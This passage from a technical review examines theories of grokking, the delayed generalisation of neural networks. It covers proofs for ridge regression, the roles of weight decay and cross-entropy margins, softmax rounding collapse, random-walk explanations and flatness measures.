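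The theorem does not fully cover any of these experiments. It assumes smoothness, and ReLU functions are not smooth. In matrix completion and the sum of waves, it excludes degenerate points, such as matrices U and V that lack full rank or coefficients with u = v = 0. These are the simple solutions that weight decay favours. The theorem can describe the first part of the slow phase, but Boursier and colleagues leave open whether the weights provably converge to such points.

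They also write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression tasks without weight decay. Blanc and colleagues' matrix-sensing experiment is a counterexample if one counts training with label noise.

### A full proof for a linear model

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved each stage of grokking for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The model fits its training data early, but its test loss stays high long afterwards before eventually becoming small.

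The model computes m fixed features of its input and learns one weight for each. It has n training examples, with n much smaller than m, and a rule of the same form produces the correct answers. The loss quickly corrects the part of the weight vector that lies in the directions the training examples span. The remaining part, at right angles to all the examples, starts at a random value, and the loss never changes it. Only weight decay does, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step. Until that part has shrunk, it spoils the predictions on new inputs.

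Let t₁ be the last step at which the training loss is still above a chosen level ε, and t₂ the first step at which the test loss is below a level c. Xu and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

t₁ ≤ n ln(6b²‖θ₀‖²/ε) / (2ηs) and t₂ ≥ ln(A) / (4ηλ).

θ₀ is the vector of initial weights, b is the largest length of a feature vector, and s is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ, where each row of Φ holds the features of one training example. A is proportional to (m − n)ν² and shrinks as c or the size of the true weights grows. The variance of the initial weights is ν². Because λ appears only in the second bound, a small enough λ makes the delay t₂ − t₁ as long as one likes.

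For random Gaussian features of length about 1, they sharpened these bounds and tested them with n = 100, m = 1,000, η = 1, ν² = 1, λ = 0.0001 and both thresholds at 0.01. In this case s is about 0.47. The formulas then put t₁ at no more than about 1,500 steps and t₂ at no less than about 12,000. The bounds and the measured times changed in the same way as the settings changed:

- **Weight decay.** The time t₂ is proportional to 1/λ, so halving λ doubles it and leaves t₁ about the same. The delay disappears once λ is comparable to s/n, about 0.005 here, because both parts of the weights then shrink at similar speeds.
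- **Initial weights.** Both times grow with the logarithm of ν², but t₂ grows much faster. Raising ν² tenfold adds about 11,000 steps to the bound on t₂ and only about 250 to the bound on t₁. When ν² falls below about 0.09, the bound on t₂ drops to zero and no longer guarantees any delay.
- **Training examples.** Fewer examples lengthen the delay mainly by making the fit faster.
- **Features.** Adding more of them has little effect on either time.

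The learning rate appears in the same place in both formulas. Changing it rescales both times equally and leaves their ratio alone.

Xu and colleagues saw the same dependence on these settings in a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trainable. In that experiment the correct output was always zero, so shrinking the weights was bound to help.

A similar caution applies to their linear test. The true weights had length 1, spread over 1,000 features, so a model that always predicts zero has a test loss of about 0.001, already below the threshold of 0.01. The model with 100 examples can learn only about a tenth of the true weights and ends at a test loss of about 0.0009. Crossing the threshold therefore shows that the model has lost its random initial weights, not that it has learned the rule. The part of the theorem that guarantees a small final test loss requires far more than 100 examples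 at this threshold.

The ridge model also helps to explain the flat stretch in plots of grokking. Once the model has fitted its data, its test loss falls by about the same small fraction at every step, so there is no real plateau. These plots normally use a logarithmic time axis, which makes the steady decline look like a long flat line followed by a drop. Xu and colleagues found that a plateau does appear in the share of test predictions with a squared error below a threshold, because a prediction can improve for a long time before its error falls below that threshold. Accuracy in a classification task can plateau for the same reason.

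### The time scale in networks that grok

Several of these results concern tiny models or squared error, whereas most networks that grok are classifiers trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient. The time scale 1/(ηλ) holds up fairly well there. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* predicts a delay of order

(1/(ηλ)) × ln(squared norm at the fit / squared norm after generalising).

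The logarithm appears because weight decay shrinks the weights by a constant factor per step. Across 293 runs on modular arithmetic and sparse parity, the delay was close to inversely proportional to both λ and η. The norm shrank about 1.4 times as fast as ηλ alone would imply. In the sparse-parity runs, where there was no delay, the norm ended larger than it was when the network first fitted its data. The derivation treats the network as linear in its weights near the fit. This formally requires a width of well over 2,000, but the networks had a width of 128, so the measurements support the law better than the proof does. Networks trained with plain SGD did not grok at the settings where those trained with AdamW did.

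In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) measured the weight norm at the moment two-layer networks generalised on modular addition. With λ = 3, changing the learning rate tenfold changed the time to generalise sevenfold, but the norm at that moment stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. This is what we would expect if the learning rate sets how fast the weights move along a fixed route.

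They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The networks generalised at every norm they tried, from 15% below the usual one to 15% above it. A higher norm only slowed them, with each extra 10% roughly doubling the time they took. These networks therefore don't need a falling norm to generalise, although a smaller norm speeds it up. The size of the effect depends on the network's design. Layer normalisation weakens the link between the norm and the timing because it makes the function the network computes depend less on the size of the weights.

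### When the smaller solution is worse

Boursier and colleagues and Muşat prove that the norm of the weights falls as they move along the floor. The test loss falls with it only if solutions with a smaller norm also predict better. Xu and colleagues raise this objection to the two-phase theorem, which doesn't prove that the landing point generalises badly or that the final point generalises well.

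Weight decay raises the test error in the two-weight example if the true rule is 2x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂. The model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ again learns from the one example x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 with the answer 2. This example fits both rules, so training is identical. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights reach (0, 2), which is now exactly right, and weight decay then moves them to (1, 1). For test inputs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, this move raises the mean squared test error from 0 to 2, while the training loss stays near zero. Under the original rule, the same move lowers the test error from 2 to 0. Stopping early would therefore help only under the new rule, but the training data fit both rules and can't be used to tell which is true.

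Even when the rule is addition, whether weight decay finds the correct weights depends on the training example. If the model learns from 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 1 + 1 = 2, the smallest weights that fit are 0.6 and 1.2. When training starts from (−1, 1), moving along the floor lowers the test error from 3.2 to 0.2. It stops there because the correct weights, (1, 1), have a larger norm.

The effect of weight decay also depends on how the model represents its coefficients. If each of the two coefficients is a product of two weights, as in the sum of waves, then weight decay minimises the sum of their absolute values. For the example 1 + 2 = 3, the pair with the smallest sum is 0 and 1.5, which has a test error of 1.25. This pair is worse for addition, but it would be perfect if the true rule ignored the first number.

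Measurements on real networks are consistent with this. Truong and colleagues list studies, including one on handwritten digits and film reviews, in which networks generalised late while their weight norm was growing, in some cases without any weight decay. In another study, training that favoured sparse or low-rank weights produced delayed generalisation, and the ordinary norm often rose as test performance improved.

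## Classification losses, whose floor never becomes level

Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, which, unlike squared error, approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. The valley floor therefore always slopes, and gradient descent keeps moving along it even without noise or weight decay. But the slope gets gentler as the fit improves, so the movement becomes extremely slow. The two-phase theorem of Boursier and colleagues does not cover this case.

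### A margin that grows like a logarithm

A classifier computes one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right class.

With two classes, the margin m is the logit of the right class minus the other logit. With more classes, m is the logit of the right class minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other logits. The loss is exactly ln(1 + e^−m), which is within 3% of e^−m once m is above 3.

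Suppose that a model has one weight, which equals the margin on its only training example, and that the loss is e^−m. The slope also has size e^−m, so each step adds ηe^−m to m. This raises e^m by about η per step. Starting from m = 0, the margin after k steps is therefore about ln(1 + ηk), and the loss is about 1/(1 + ηk). With η = 0.1:

| Steps | Margin | Loss, and size of the slope |
|---|---|---|
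| 100 | 2.4 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 11.5 | 0.00001 |
| 100 million | 16.1 | 0.0000001 |

Each hundredfold increase in steps adds only about 4.6 to the margin. The loss falls as 1/t, more slowly than on the quartic floor x⁴/4, where it falls as 1/t². The curvature is also e^−m, so larger learning rates become stable as training goes on. Dividing the learning rate by the current loss would cancel the factor e^−m in the gradient, and the margin would then grow by η at every step.

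### Why the direction keeps turning

Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by ten makes every margin ten times larger but changes no prediction. Its accuracy depends only on the direction of the weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where that direction ends up when some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. They proved that after t steps the weights are

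w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder,

where the remainder stays bounded for almost every data set. Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its direction is the max-margin direction, which places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

Each example pulls on the weights with a strength of e^(−margin). Suppose the examples (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) both belong to the positive class, and the weights are (0, 4). The margins are 6 and 2, so the second example pulls e⁴, or about 55, times as hard as the first. Gradient descent therefore turns the weights towards the second example until the margins are nearly equal. The max-margin direction for these two examples gives both inputs equal weight.

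The weight vector turns slowly because the remainder does not shrink but only becomes small relative to ŵ ln t, so the distance to the max-margin direction falls as 1/ln t. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, while the loss falls a thousandfold. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for the exponential loss, learning rates that compensate for the vanishing gradient make the distance fall as ln t/√t instead. Leaving out constant factors, that is about 0.014 after a million steps, compared with 0.072 for 1/ln t.

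The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) connects this to generalisation: by standard bounds, a classifier with a large margin on its training data also does well on new data. Soudry and colleagues saw a slow improvement of this kind in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay:

| Passes through the data | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
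|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell, because larger weights make the remaining wrong predictions more confident. A rising test loss is therefore a poor reason to stop training a classifier. But after the model had fit the training data, the error fell by only 0.2 percentage points over the last 3,600 passes. The theorem covers only linear models and some networks with a single trainable layer. Adam, the usual optimiser in grokking experiments, ended up in a different direction in a test on a small data set.

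### Late generalisation without weight decay

The model px + qy can grok with this loss. Suppose it outputs "yes" when px + qy is positive, the correct output is "yes" when x + y is positive, and the only training example is x = 1, y = 1. The margin is p + q. At p = 6 and q = −4 the margin is 2, so the model already classifies the training example correctly. But it misclassifies the test example x = 0, y = 1, because q is negative.

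As with squared error, gradient steps never change p − q, which stays at 10. But with the loss e^−m, p + q keeps growing, and q becomes positive when p + q passes 10, which takes about 110,000 steps at η = 0.1. Starting from p = 3 and q = −1, where p − q is 4, it takes about 240 steps. Each extra unit of p − q multiplies the number of steps by about e.

In this model, the faulty part of the weights never shrinks, but the useful part, which grows logarithmically, slowly outgrows it. Weight decay would shrink the faulty part directly, which is much faster when the useful part would otherwise have to grow a lot.

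### An early bias and a late one

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* gives a precise time for the change from overfitting to generalising when the initial weights are large and weight decay is small. Suppose the initial weights are a fixed vector scaled up by a factor α. For a long time, gradient flow with weight decay λ mainly shrinks the weights, to about αe^−λt times that vector at time t, and barely changes their direction.

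The network can still fit its training data during this time. In the networks that the theorem covers, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is usually the number of layers. While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction can therefore correct the output, and the network acts like a linear model whose features never change. This ends when αe^−λt falls to about 1, at time (ln α)/λ. The transition becomes sharp as α grows, so that the network still gives the linear model's answers at 99% of that time, and before 101% of it the weights reach a point that meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin.

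In one experiment, a two-layer ReLU network was trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001. It fitted the training data within a million steps, and its test accuracy jumped after about ten million. With these values, the time scale 1/(ηλ) is five million steps.

The late bias helps only if it suits the task. In one test, each example had 100,000 inputs, three of which determined the label, and the model trained on 256 examples. The early bias favours a small sum of squared coefficients, for which standard bounds require on the order of 300,000 examples. The late bias favours a small sum of absolute values, which requires on the order of a hundred, and the model grokked. In a second test, with 32 examples from a rule that suited the early bias, test accuracy reached 100% and later fell to nearly 50%, which the paper calls "misgrokking".

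Without weight decay, the addition network also generalised, but far more gradually. The experiment divided the learning rate by the loss to speed up training, and measured time as the sum of the learning rates. Test accuracy rose from about zero to 100% between a time of 10^100 and a time of 10^10,000. Training at a fixed learning rate could not reach even the start of that range in practice. The range is plausible for a logarithmic process, though, because ln t grows only from 230 to 23,000 over it.

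### From fixed features to learned ones

Researchers say training is in the lazy regime while the network acts like a linear model with fixed features, and in the rich regime while its features change. The model uv shows why large weights make a network lazy. At u = v = 10, raising the output from 100 to 101 changes each weight by only 0.5%, so the gradient of the output, (v, u), barely changes. At u = v = 1, raising the output from 1 to 2 changes each weight by 41%, so the gradient also changes by 41%.

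Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that grokking is a late move from the lazy regime to the rich one. Their main test used squared error and plain gradient descent, with no weight decay. A two-layer network had to learn the square of one weighted sum of its inputs, but its initial features were much better suited to linear functions. It first fitted the training data partly with a linear function, which raised the test loss. After one to two thousand passes, its weights began to align with those in the target sum, and the test loss fell. The training loss was low but not yet zero, so the gradient could still move the weights.

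With D inputs, the fixed features need on the order of D² examples to learn such a function, while learned features need on the order of D. The delay should therefore appear at training-set sizes between the two. In one comparison, the network failed to generalise with 50 examples, grokked with 120 and generalised without a delay with 500.

Kumar and colleagues then multiplied the network's output by a constant, which changes how lazy the network is without changing its initial weights. A larger constant lengthened the delay, and a small one removed it. Changing the constant also controlled the delay on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer trained with cross-entropy loss and AdamW. In both the squaring task and a modular addition task without weight decay, the weight norm rose while the network generalised. In this account, large initial weights matter because they make the network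 lazy.

Later work has accepted much of this. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) attributes grokking to a poor starting point, which smaller initial weights or larger targets can correct. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still calls the causal role of the weight norm unclear.

The account is weaker for the networks in which grokking is best known. Kumar and colleagues found that their transformer departed early from its linear approximation and still grokked, and they concluded that the move from lazy to rich is sufficient but not necessary for grokking. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) varied the output constant in deeper networks and in networks with cross-entropy loss, all without weight decay. The constant changed how long the networks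 took to fit the training data, but no value produced grokking. They traced the failure with cross-entropy to rounding errors.

### When rounding stops the movement

Because computers store numbers with limited precision, adding anything below about 0.00000006 to 1 in the common 32-bit format gives exactly 1. The softmax adds e^−m to 1, so when the margin m is large enough, the computed probability of the right class is exactly 1 and the computed loss is exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

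*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the critical margin as about 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit. In the one-weight model with η = 0.1, gradient descent would reach these margins after about 2,400, 160 million and 9 × 10^16 steps, respectively. Adam reaches them much sooner because its steps don't shrink with the gradient.

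The collapse affects only part of the gradient. Normally, the push that raises the correct logit exactly balances the pushes that lower the others. After the collapse, the push on the correct logit is zero, but the others remain. For example, with logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first is correct, the true loss is about 0.00000003, but standard programs return zero for both the loss and the gradient of the first logit.

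Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With enough training data, the networks began to generalise but stopped improving when the collapse set in. They stopped earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. With only 40% of the addition table, the collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all. To check the cause, the researchers removed the right-class gradient at step 6,000 from a network that was generalising normally, and it stopped improving too.

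Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces e^x in the softmax with x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones, which keeps the terms of the sum closer in size. Trained on 40% of the table without weight decay, the network now grokked, and its weight norm grew substantially as it did. However, besides changing the rounding, StableMax makes the loss fall as a power of the logits instead of exponentially. Soudry and colleagues report that with such losses even a linear classifier does not converge to the max-margin direction.

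The second remedy addresses the cause of the large logits. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss by scaling up its logits without changing any prediction. Many networks can do this by lengthening their weights in their current direction. Prieto and colleagues found that after the network had fitted the training data, the updates aligned closely with this direction, reaching a cosine of up to 0.9 in the output layers. Their optimiser, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights. In the model px + qy, starting from p = 6 and q = −4, this cuts the delay from about 110,000 steps to about 11,000, because the weights turn before the margin has grown so large.

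A transformer with the SGD version of ⊥Grad reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without first overfitting. On modular addition, ⊥Grad also generalised sooner than the best setting of weight decay. The benefits mostly disappeared on larger tasks, where the ordinary method included weight decay:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | WikiText, right word among top five |
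|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 87.2% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| StableMax | 87.0% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 51.9% |
| ⊥Grad | 87.2% | 62.7% | 69.0% | 59.6% |

Barron and colleagues tested the rounding explanation more cleanly by correcting the arithmetic without changing the loss. They computed the gradient for the right class without adding e^−m to 1. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay, the standard and corrected versions both reached 61% test accuracy. When the margin passed 16.6 around step 1,250, the standard version's training loss spiked and its test accuracy dropped to 23%, while the corrected version went on to reach 85%.

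Adam causes the spike. While the computed gradients are almost zero, Adam's record of their recent size decays. When a few examples slip back below the critical margin, their gradients return, and Adam divides them by a very small number and takes a huge step. Prieto and colleagues had suggested that such spikes might help networks generalise by undoing the collapse. In Barron and colleagues' runs with weight decay, the spikes slowed generalisation, and average test accuracy was 94%, against 100% for the corrected version.

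Barron and colleagues also found that the margin stops growing when Adam is combined with weight decay, but keeps rising without weight decay. Adam adds a small constant ε to the denominator of its update, so its steps shrink once the gradients are smaller than ε. Weight decay then balances these steps at a margin of about ln(1/ε). For the usual ε of 10^−8, this margin is 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit, which is why the spikes are common at the default setting.

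### Channels to infinity in regression

Weights can also diverge under squared error. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) describes long channels in which the input weights of two neurons become equal while their output weights grow without limit, one positive and one negative.

Suppose two neurons compute σ((w + ε)x) and σ((w − ε)x), where σ is a smooth function, and have output weights A and −A. When A is large and ε is small, their contributions nearly cancel, leaving a sum of approximately 2Aε × x × σ′(wx), where σ′ is the slope of σ. The approximation becomes exact in the limit as A grows and ε shrinks with Aε fixed. In that limit, the pair multiplies the input by a gate, σ′(wx), which a single neuron of this kind cannot do. If the best fit to the data requires such a gate, the loss approaches its lowest value only as A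 grows without bound.

Martinelli and colleagues found the channels by copying a neuron in a small trained network and dividing its output weight between the two copies. The possible divisions form a line of constant loss. The team started just beside this line and followed gradient flow with an accurate numerical solver. Some paths entered a channel parallel to the line.

They then trained networks from ordinary random weights on several regression tasks. On every task, a substantial share of runs ended in channels, and the share was larger when the target function was rough. Training losses in the channels were similar to those at ordinary minima.

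Along a channel, the loss exceeds its limiting value by an amount proportional to ε², or equivalently to 1/A². The slope is therefore proportional to 1/A³, and under gradient flow A grows only as the fourth root of time. Making the output weights ten times larger takes 10,000 times as much training time and reduces the excess loss 100-fold. The same increase in training time reduces the loss of the one-weight classifier 10,000-fold.

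The solver never stopped in a channel, but 1/ε never exceeded a few hundred. To go further, Martinelli and colleagues alternated gradient flow with jumps that divided ε by a constant. The loss kept falling and the other quantities settled, as expected if the minimum is at infinity. For a network with four weights, they confirmed by calculation that such minima exist and that one of them is the best solution.

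Training with ordinary steps does not get that far. The curvature across a channel grows as 1/ε², whereas in the one-weight classifier it shrinks. Gradient descent therefore gets stuck when the sharpness reaches 2/η, and a learning rate a hundred times smaller makes the final output weights only ten times larger. In the four-weight example, SGD and Adam reached the entrance to a channel and soon got stuck at a point that looks like an ordinary flat minimum. The network already computes an approximate gate there, so it gains most of the benefit without moving further along the channel.

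## Whether a walk along the floor explains delayed generalisation

One of the earliest theories of grokking explains it by random movement alone. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) attributes the theory to Beren Millidge, who suggested in 2022 that SGD performs a random walk over the weight settings that fit the training data.

### A search by chance

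In this theory, training first brings the weights to a more or less arbitrary point of the zero-loss set. Most such points fit the training examples without capturing the rule behind them, so the test loss is high. Gradient noise then moves the weights at random along the floor. After a long time they enter a region where the network also predicts new examples correctly, and the test loss falls. In the model px + qy, the weights might first reach p = 3, q = −1, then wander along the line p + q = 2 until they come close to p = q = 1.

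The theory accounts for several facts with few assumptions. The training loss stays flat because it is the same everywhere on the floor, and the wait is long because diffusion is slow. Weight decay shortens the wait because it keeps the walk near the origin, which leaves much less floor to search. In 10,000 dimensions, reducing a ball's radius by 1% reduces its volume by a factor of more than 10^43. This helps if the solutions that generalise have small weights.

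But a purely random walk does not favour regions that generalise, and nothing keeps it in one. Noise that acts across the ravine could create a bias, because it makes the weights drift towards flatter parts of the floor. Kozyrev instead attributes the bias to the amount of room around the floor. He models training as gradient descent with equal random noise on every weight, so the weights behave like a particle in Brownian motion. In the long run, the particle spends time at each place in proportion to e^(−loss/θ), where the temperature θ measures the strength of the noise.

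The loss is zero all along the floor, so the time spent near any part of it depends only on how much low-loss space surrounds that part. With one steep direction of curvature h, the time is proportional to 1/√h. With several steep directions, these factors multiply. If two regions of the same extent each have 100 steep directions, and every curvature in one is half that in the other, the weights spend 2^50, or about 10^15, times as long in the flatter region. Kozyrev compares grokking to a chemical reaction driven by entropy, and assumes that the true solution, such as an algorithm for modular addition, lies in one of the wide valleys.

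His model also predicts how the delay depends on the amount of training data. If each additional example removes the same fraction of the zero-loss set, the region where the walk starts shrinks exponentially as the training set grows, while the region around the true solution, which fits every example, hardly changes. In the model, the time needed to leave a region is proportional to its volume, so the delay should fall exponentially with the amount of data. Power and colleagues observed a dependence of this kind.

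The walk can succeed only if the floor connects its starting point to a solution that generalises. This is the theory's safest assumption, because spare neurons join separate minima into one connected set, and Muşat's simulated network learned to generalise while its training loss stayed at zero.

### Why a thousand steps need not imply a million

Kozyrev also explains the length of the wait. The weights drift down to the floor but diffuse along it, so if both stages cover similar distances, the second should take the square of the number of steps in the first. This matches the results of Power and colleagues, who reported a thousand steps for the first stage and a million for the second.

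The argument leaves out the length of the steps. Covering a distance D takes D/ℓ steps if each has length ℓ and they all point the same way. A random walk with steps of length s needs about (D/s)² of them. Combining the two gives

steps to diffuse = (ℓ/s)² × (steps to descend)².

The square law therefore holds only if ℓ and s are equal. If the random steps are a tenth as long as the descent steps, a network that fits its data in 1,000 steps needs 100 million to diffuse the same distance. If the random steps are ten times as long, it needs 10,000. The two lengths need not be equal, because the slope of the loss determines the length of the descent steps and the strength of the noise determines the length of the random ones.

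In the equation Kozyrev uses, the descent steps are proportional to the learning rate and the random steps to its square root, so the two cannot stay equal in length when the learning rate changes. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps in both stages. A network that took 1,000 steps in the first stage and 1 million in the second would then take 2,000 and 2 million, but the second stage would have to take 4 million to remain the square of the first.

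A random walk can also travel far enough to reach a target and still miss it. Along a line, a random walk eventually reaches every point, but in three or more dimensions it may never reach the target. On an unbounded flat floor with d ≥ 3 dimensions, a walk that starts at a distance D from the centre of a ball of radius r has a probability of (r/D)^(d−2) of ever entering it. With 100 dimensions and a ball whose radius is 90% of the distance to its centre, that is about 1 in 30,000. Real floors can have many thousands of dimensions, so the walk needs either an enormous target or something that pulls it towards the target.

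Other networks offer a check on the numbers. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, and Nanda and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. The approximate times, next to those of three runs described earlier, are:

| Network | Steps to fit | Steps to generalise | Square of the steps to fit |
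|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Lee and colleagues | 500 | 40,000 | 250,000 |
| Notsawo and colleagues | 300 | 7,000 | 90,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Nanda and colleagues | 1,400 | 10,000 | 1,960,000 |

Outside the original run, the law overestimates the wait by a factor of 6 to 200. The comparison is not entirely fair to Kozyrev, because Notsawo and Nanda used strong weight decay, which his calculation leaves out.

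Changing only the amount of data gives a cleaner test. With less training data, the networks of Power and colleagues tended to fit sooner but took much longer to generalise. Under the square law, both times should have fallen. The law therefore conflicts with Kozyrev's own prediction that the wait grows exponentially as data become scarcer. The exponential form is uncertain, because Notsawo and colleagues found that the time to generalise followed a power law in the share of the table used for training.

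### Grokking with exact gradients

A random walk needs a source of randomness that lasts after the network has fitted its data. Mini-batch noise is a poor candidate because it vanishes or nearly vanishes once the network fits every example.

Several groups have also seen grokking without mini-batch noise. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the addition table and computed the gradient over all of it at every step, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 steps. Notsawo and colleagues also trained on full batches, as did Acharya and Dhakal in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026). *The Order Is The Message* (2026) cites a 2023 paper in which Gromov observed grokking under full-batch gradient descent. Apart from rounding errors, a full-batch run follows a single path once the starting weights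 and training set are fixed.

Batch noise is therefore not necessary for grokking, but movement that only looks random could still play a part. Adaptive optimisers can swing repeatedly between stable and unstable periods late in training. Thilak and colleagues (2022) named these swings slingshots and argued that they can cause grokking without explicit regularisation. But such instabilities were not enough in the setting of Nanda and colleagues, whose transformers never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

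In one task, random order even seems to have hindered generalisation. *The Order Is The Message* compared a systematic order of the training examples with a random one. With the systematic order, the network generalised from the first pass, without a memorising stage. With the random order, it memorised the examples completely but did not generalise within 5,000 passes. The paper's explanation is that consistent changes from batch to batch add up, whereas those from a random order mostly cancel.

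### Progress before the jump

If the network came across the generalising solution by luck, there would be no sign of it beforehand. To look for earlier signs, Nanda and colleagues worked out how their trained network adds two numbers, a and b. It places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face with 113 hours, and adds them by combining their rotations. It does this at five frequencies. For each possible answer c and each frequency w, it computes approximately cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

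They then went back through the training run with two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the network's output, so it is low once the network can add by rotation. The excluded loss is the training loss when those five frequencies are missing, so it is low as long as the network can rely on memorised answers. The run had three phases:

- Until step 1,400, the network memorised. The training loss and the excluded loss both fell, and the restricted loss stayed high.
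- From step 1,400 to step 9,400, the training loss and the test loss hardly changed. Meanwhile the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall and the weights shrank smoothly.
- From step 9,400 to step 14,000, the weights shrank sharply, the remains of the memorised solution disappeared and the test loss suddenly dropped.

The general solution had thus been growing for about 8,000 steps before this was visible in the test loss. Nanda and colleagues contrast this continuous progress with the random walk Millidge proposes.

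The result rules out a sudden discovery but is weaker evidence against slow diffusion, because the researchers chose the five frequencies after training. A random walk in many dimensions also approaches its end point steadily, and its squared distance from that point is proportional to the number of steps left. A measure based on where the network ended up will therefore tend to improve during training, whatever moved the weights. The shrinking weights are harder to reconcile with a random walk, since random steps alone make the weight vector longer.

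The shape of the path also suggests that the movement is directed rather than random. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that a single direction accounted for 68–83% of the variation in the weights during grokking on modular arithmetic. A pure random walk gives about 61%, and the measured values were 5 to 20 standard deviations above those of a random-walk model. In the runs of Notsawo and colleagues, two directions accounted for more than 98% of the variation, compared with about 76% for a random walk.

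Notsawo and colleagues also found an early sign of whether a network would generalise. They trained transformers at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps. A map of these oscillations across the settings resembled the map of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps, so a short run can help to identify promising settings. They attribute the oscillations to the weights crossing a valley that is steep in some directions and almost flat in most others, so that the weights bounce between the walls and make little progress along the floor.

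Early oscillations predict which settings lead to grokking, not which individual runs will grok, so grokking could still depend on a chance encounter thousands of steps later. The learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the speed along the valley floor, so the oscillations need not cause grokking. In the same experiments, large learning rates increased the oscillations without producing more grokking.

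### Whether the solutions that generalise are wide

Kozyrev's entropic pull helps only if the solutions that generalise have more room around them than those that don't. Power and colleagues found a first hint that they do. They trained networks from different starting weights on the table of reorderings, stopping at a step count by which about half had generalised. Networks in sharper regions had lower validation accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between sharpness and accuracy.

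Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tracked flatness during grokking. Their measure, relative flatness, combines the curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights with the size of those weights, so rescaling neurons does not change it. Low values mean a flat solution. In a two-layer transformer that learned modular arithmetic, the measure stayed high while the network memorised the training data and dropped sharply as it began to generalise.

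To test for a causal role, the researchers added a term to the loss that rewards sharp solutions. When they kept this term throughout training, an image classifier reached about 60% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 78% without it, and a vision transformer reached 38% instead of 43% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When they removed the term partway through training, validation accuracy rose sharply, much as it does in grokking. On CIFAR-10, the measure fell from about 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training.

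The experiment shows that pressure towards sharp solutions can delay generalisation. It is less clear that sharpness itself caused the delay, because the added term has an effect only while the network's predictions are uncertain, and so competes with the ordinary training loss. The recovery also relied on standard regularisation. Han and colleagues note that pressure towards flatter solutions does not improve generalisation much.

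Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, reached the opposite conclusion about grokking. They moved away from the trained weights in 500 random directions, recorded how far they could go before the training loss passed a threshold, and converted these distances into a volume. On arithmetic modulo 97, with about a third of the table used for training, the volume shrank steadily, even while test accuracy was flat. Between 500 and 5,000 passes, the training loss hardly changed, but the volume fell a lot and test accuracy rose sharply. On handwritten digits, the volume did not shrink as much.

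Acharya and Dhakal also argue that the general solution is the sharper one. They trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 41, and found that the sharpness of the general solution was 721 times the initial stability limit. Adam's steps get shorter as its record of squared gradients grows, which raises the limit. In their view, the delay is the time this record takes to grow enough for the weights to settle in the sharp region. However, the figure of 721 compares the general solution with a limit calculated for a record of zero, not with the memorising solution, so it does not show which of the two solutions is sharper.

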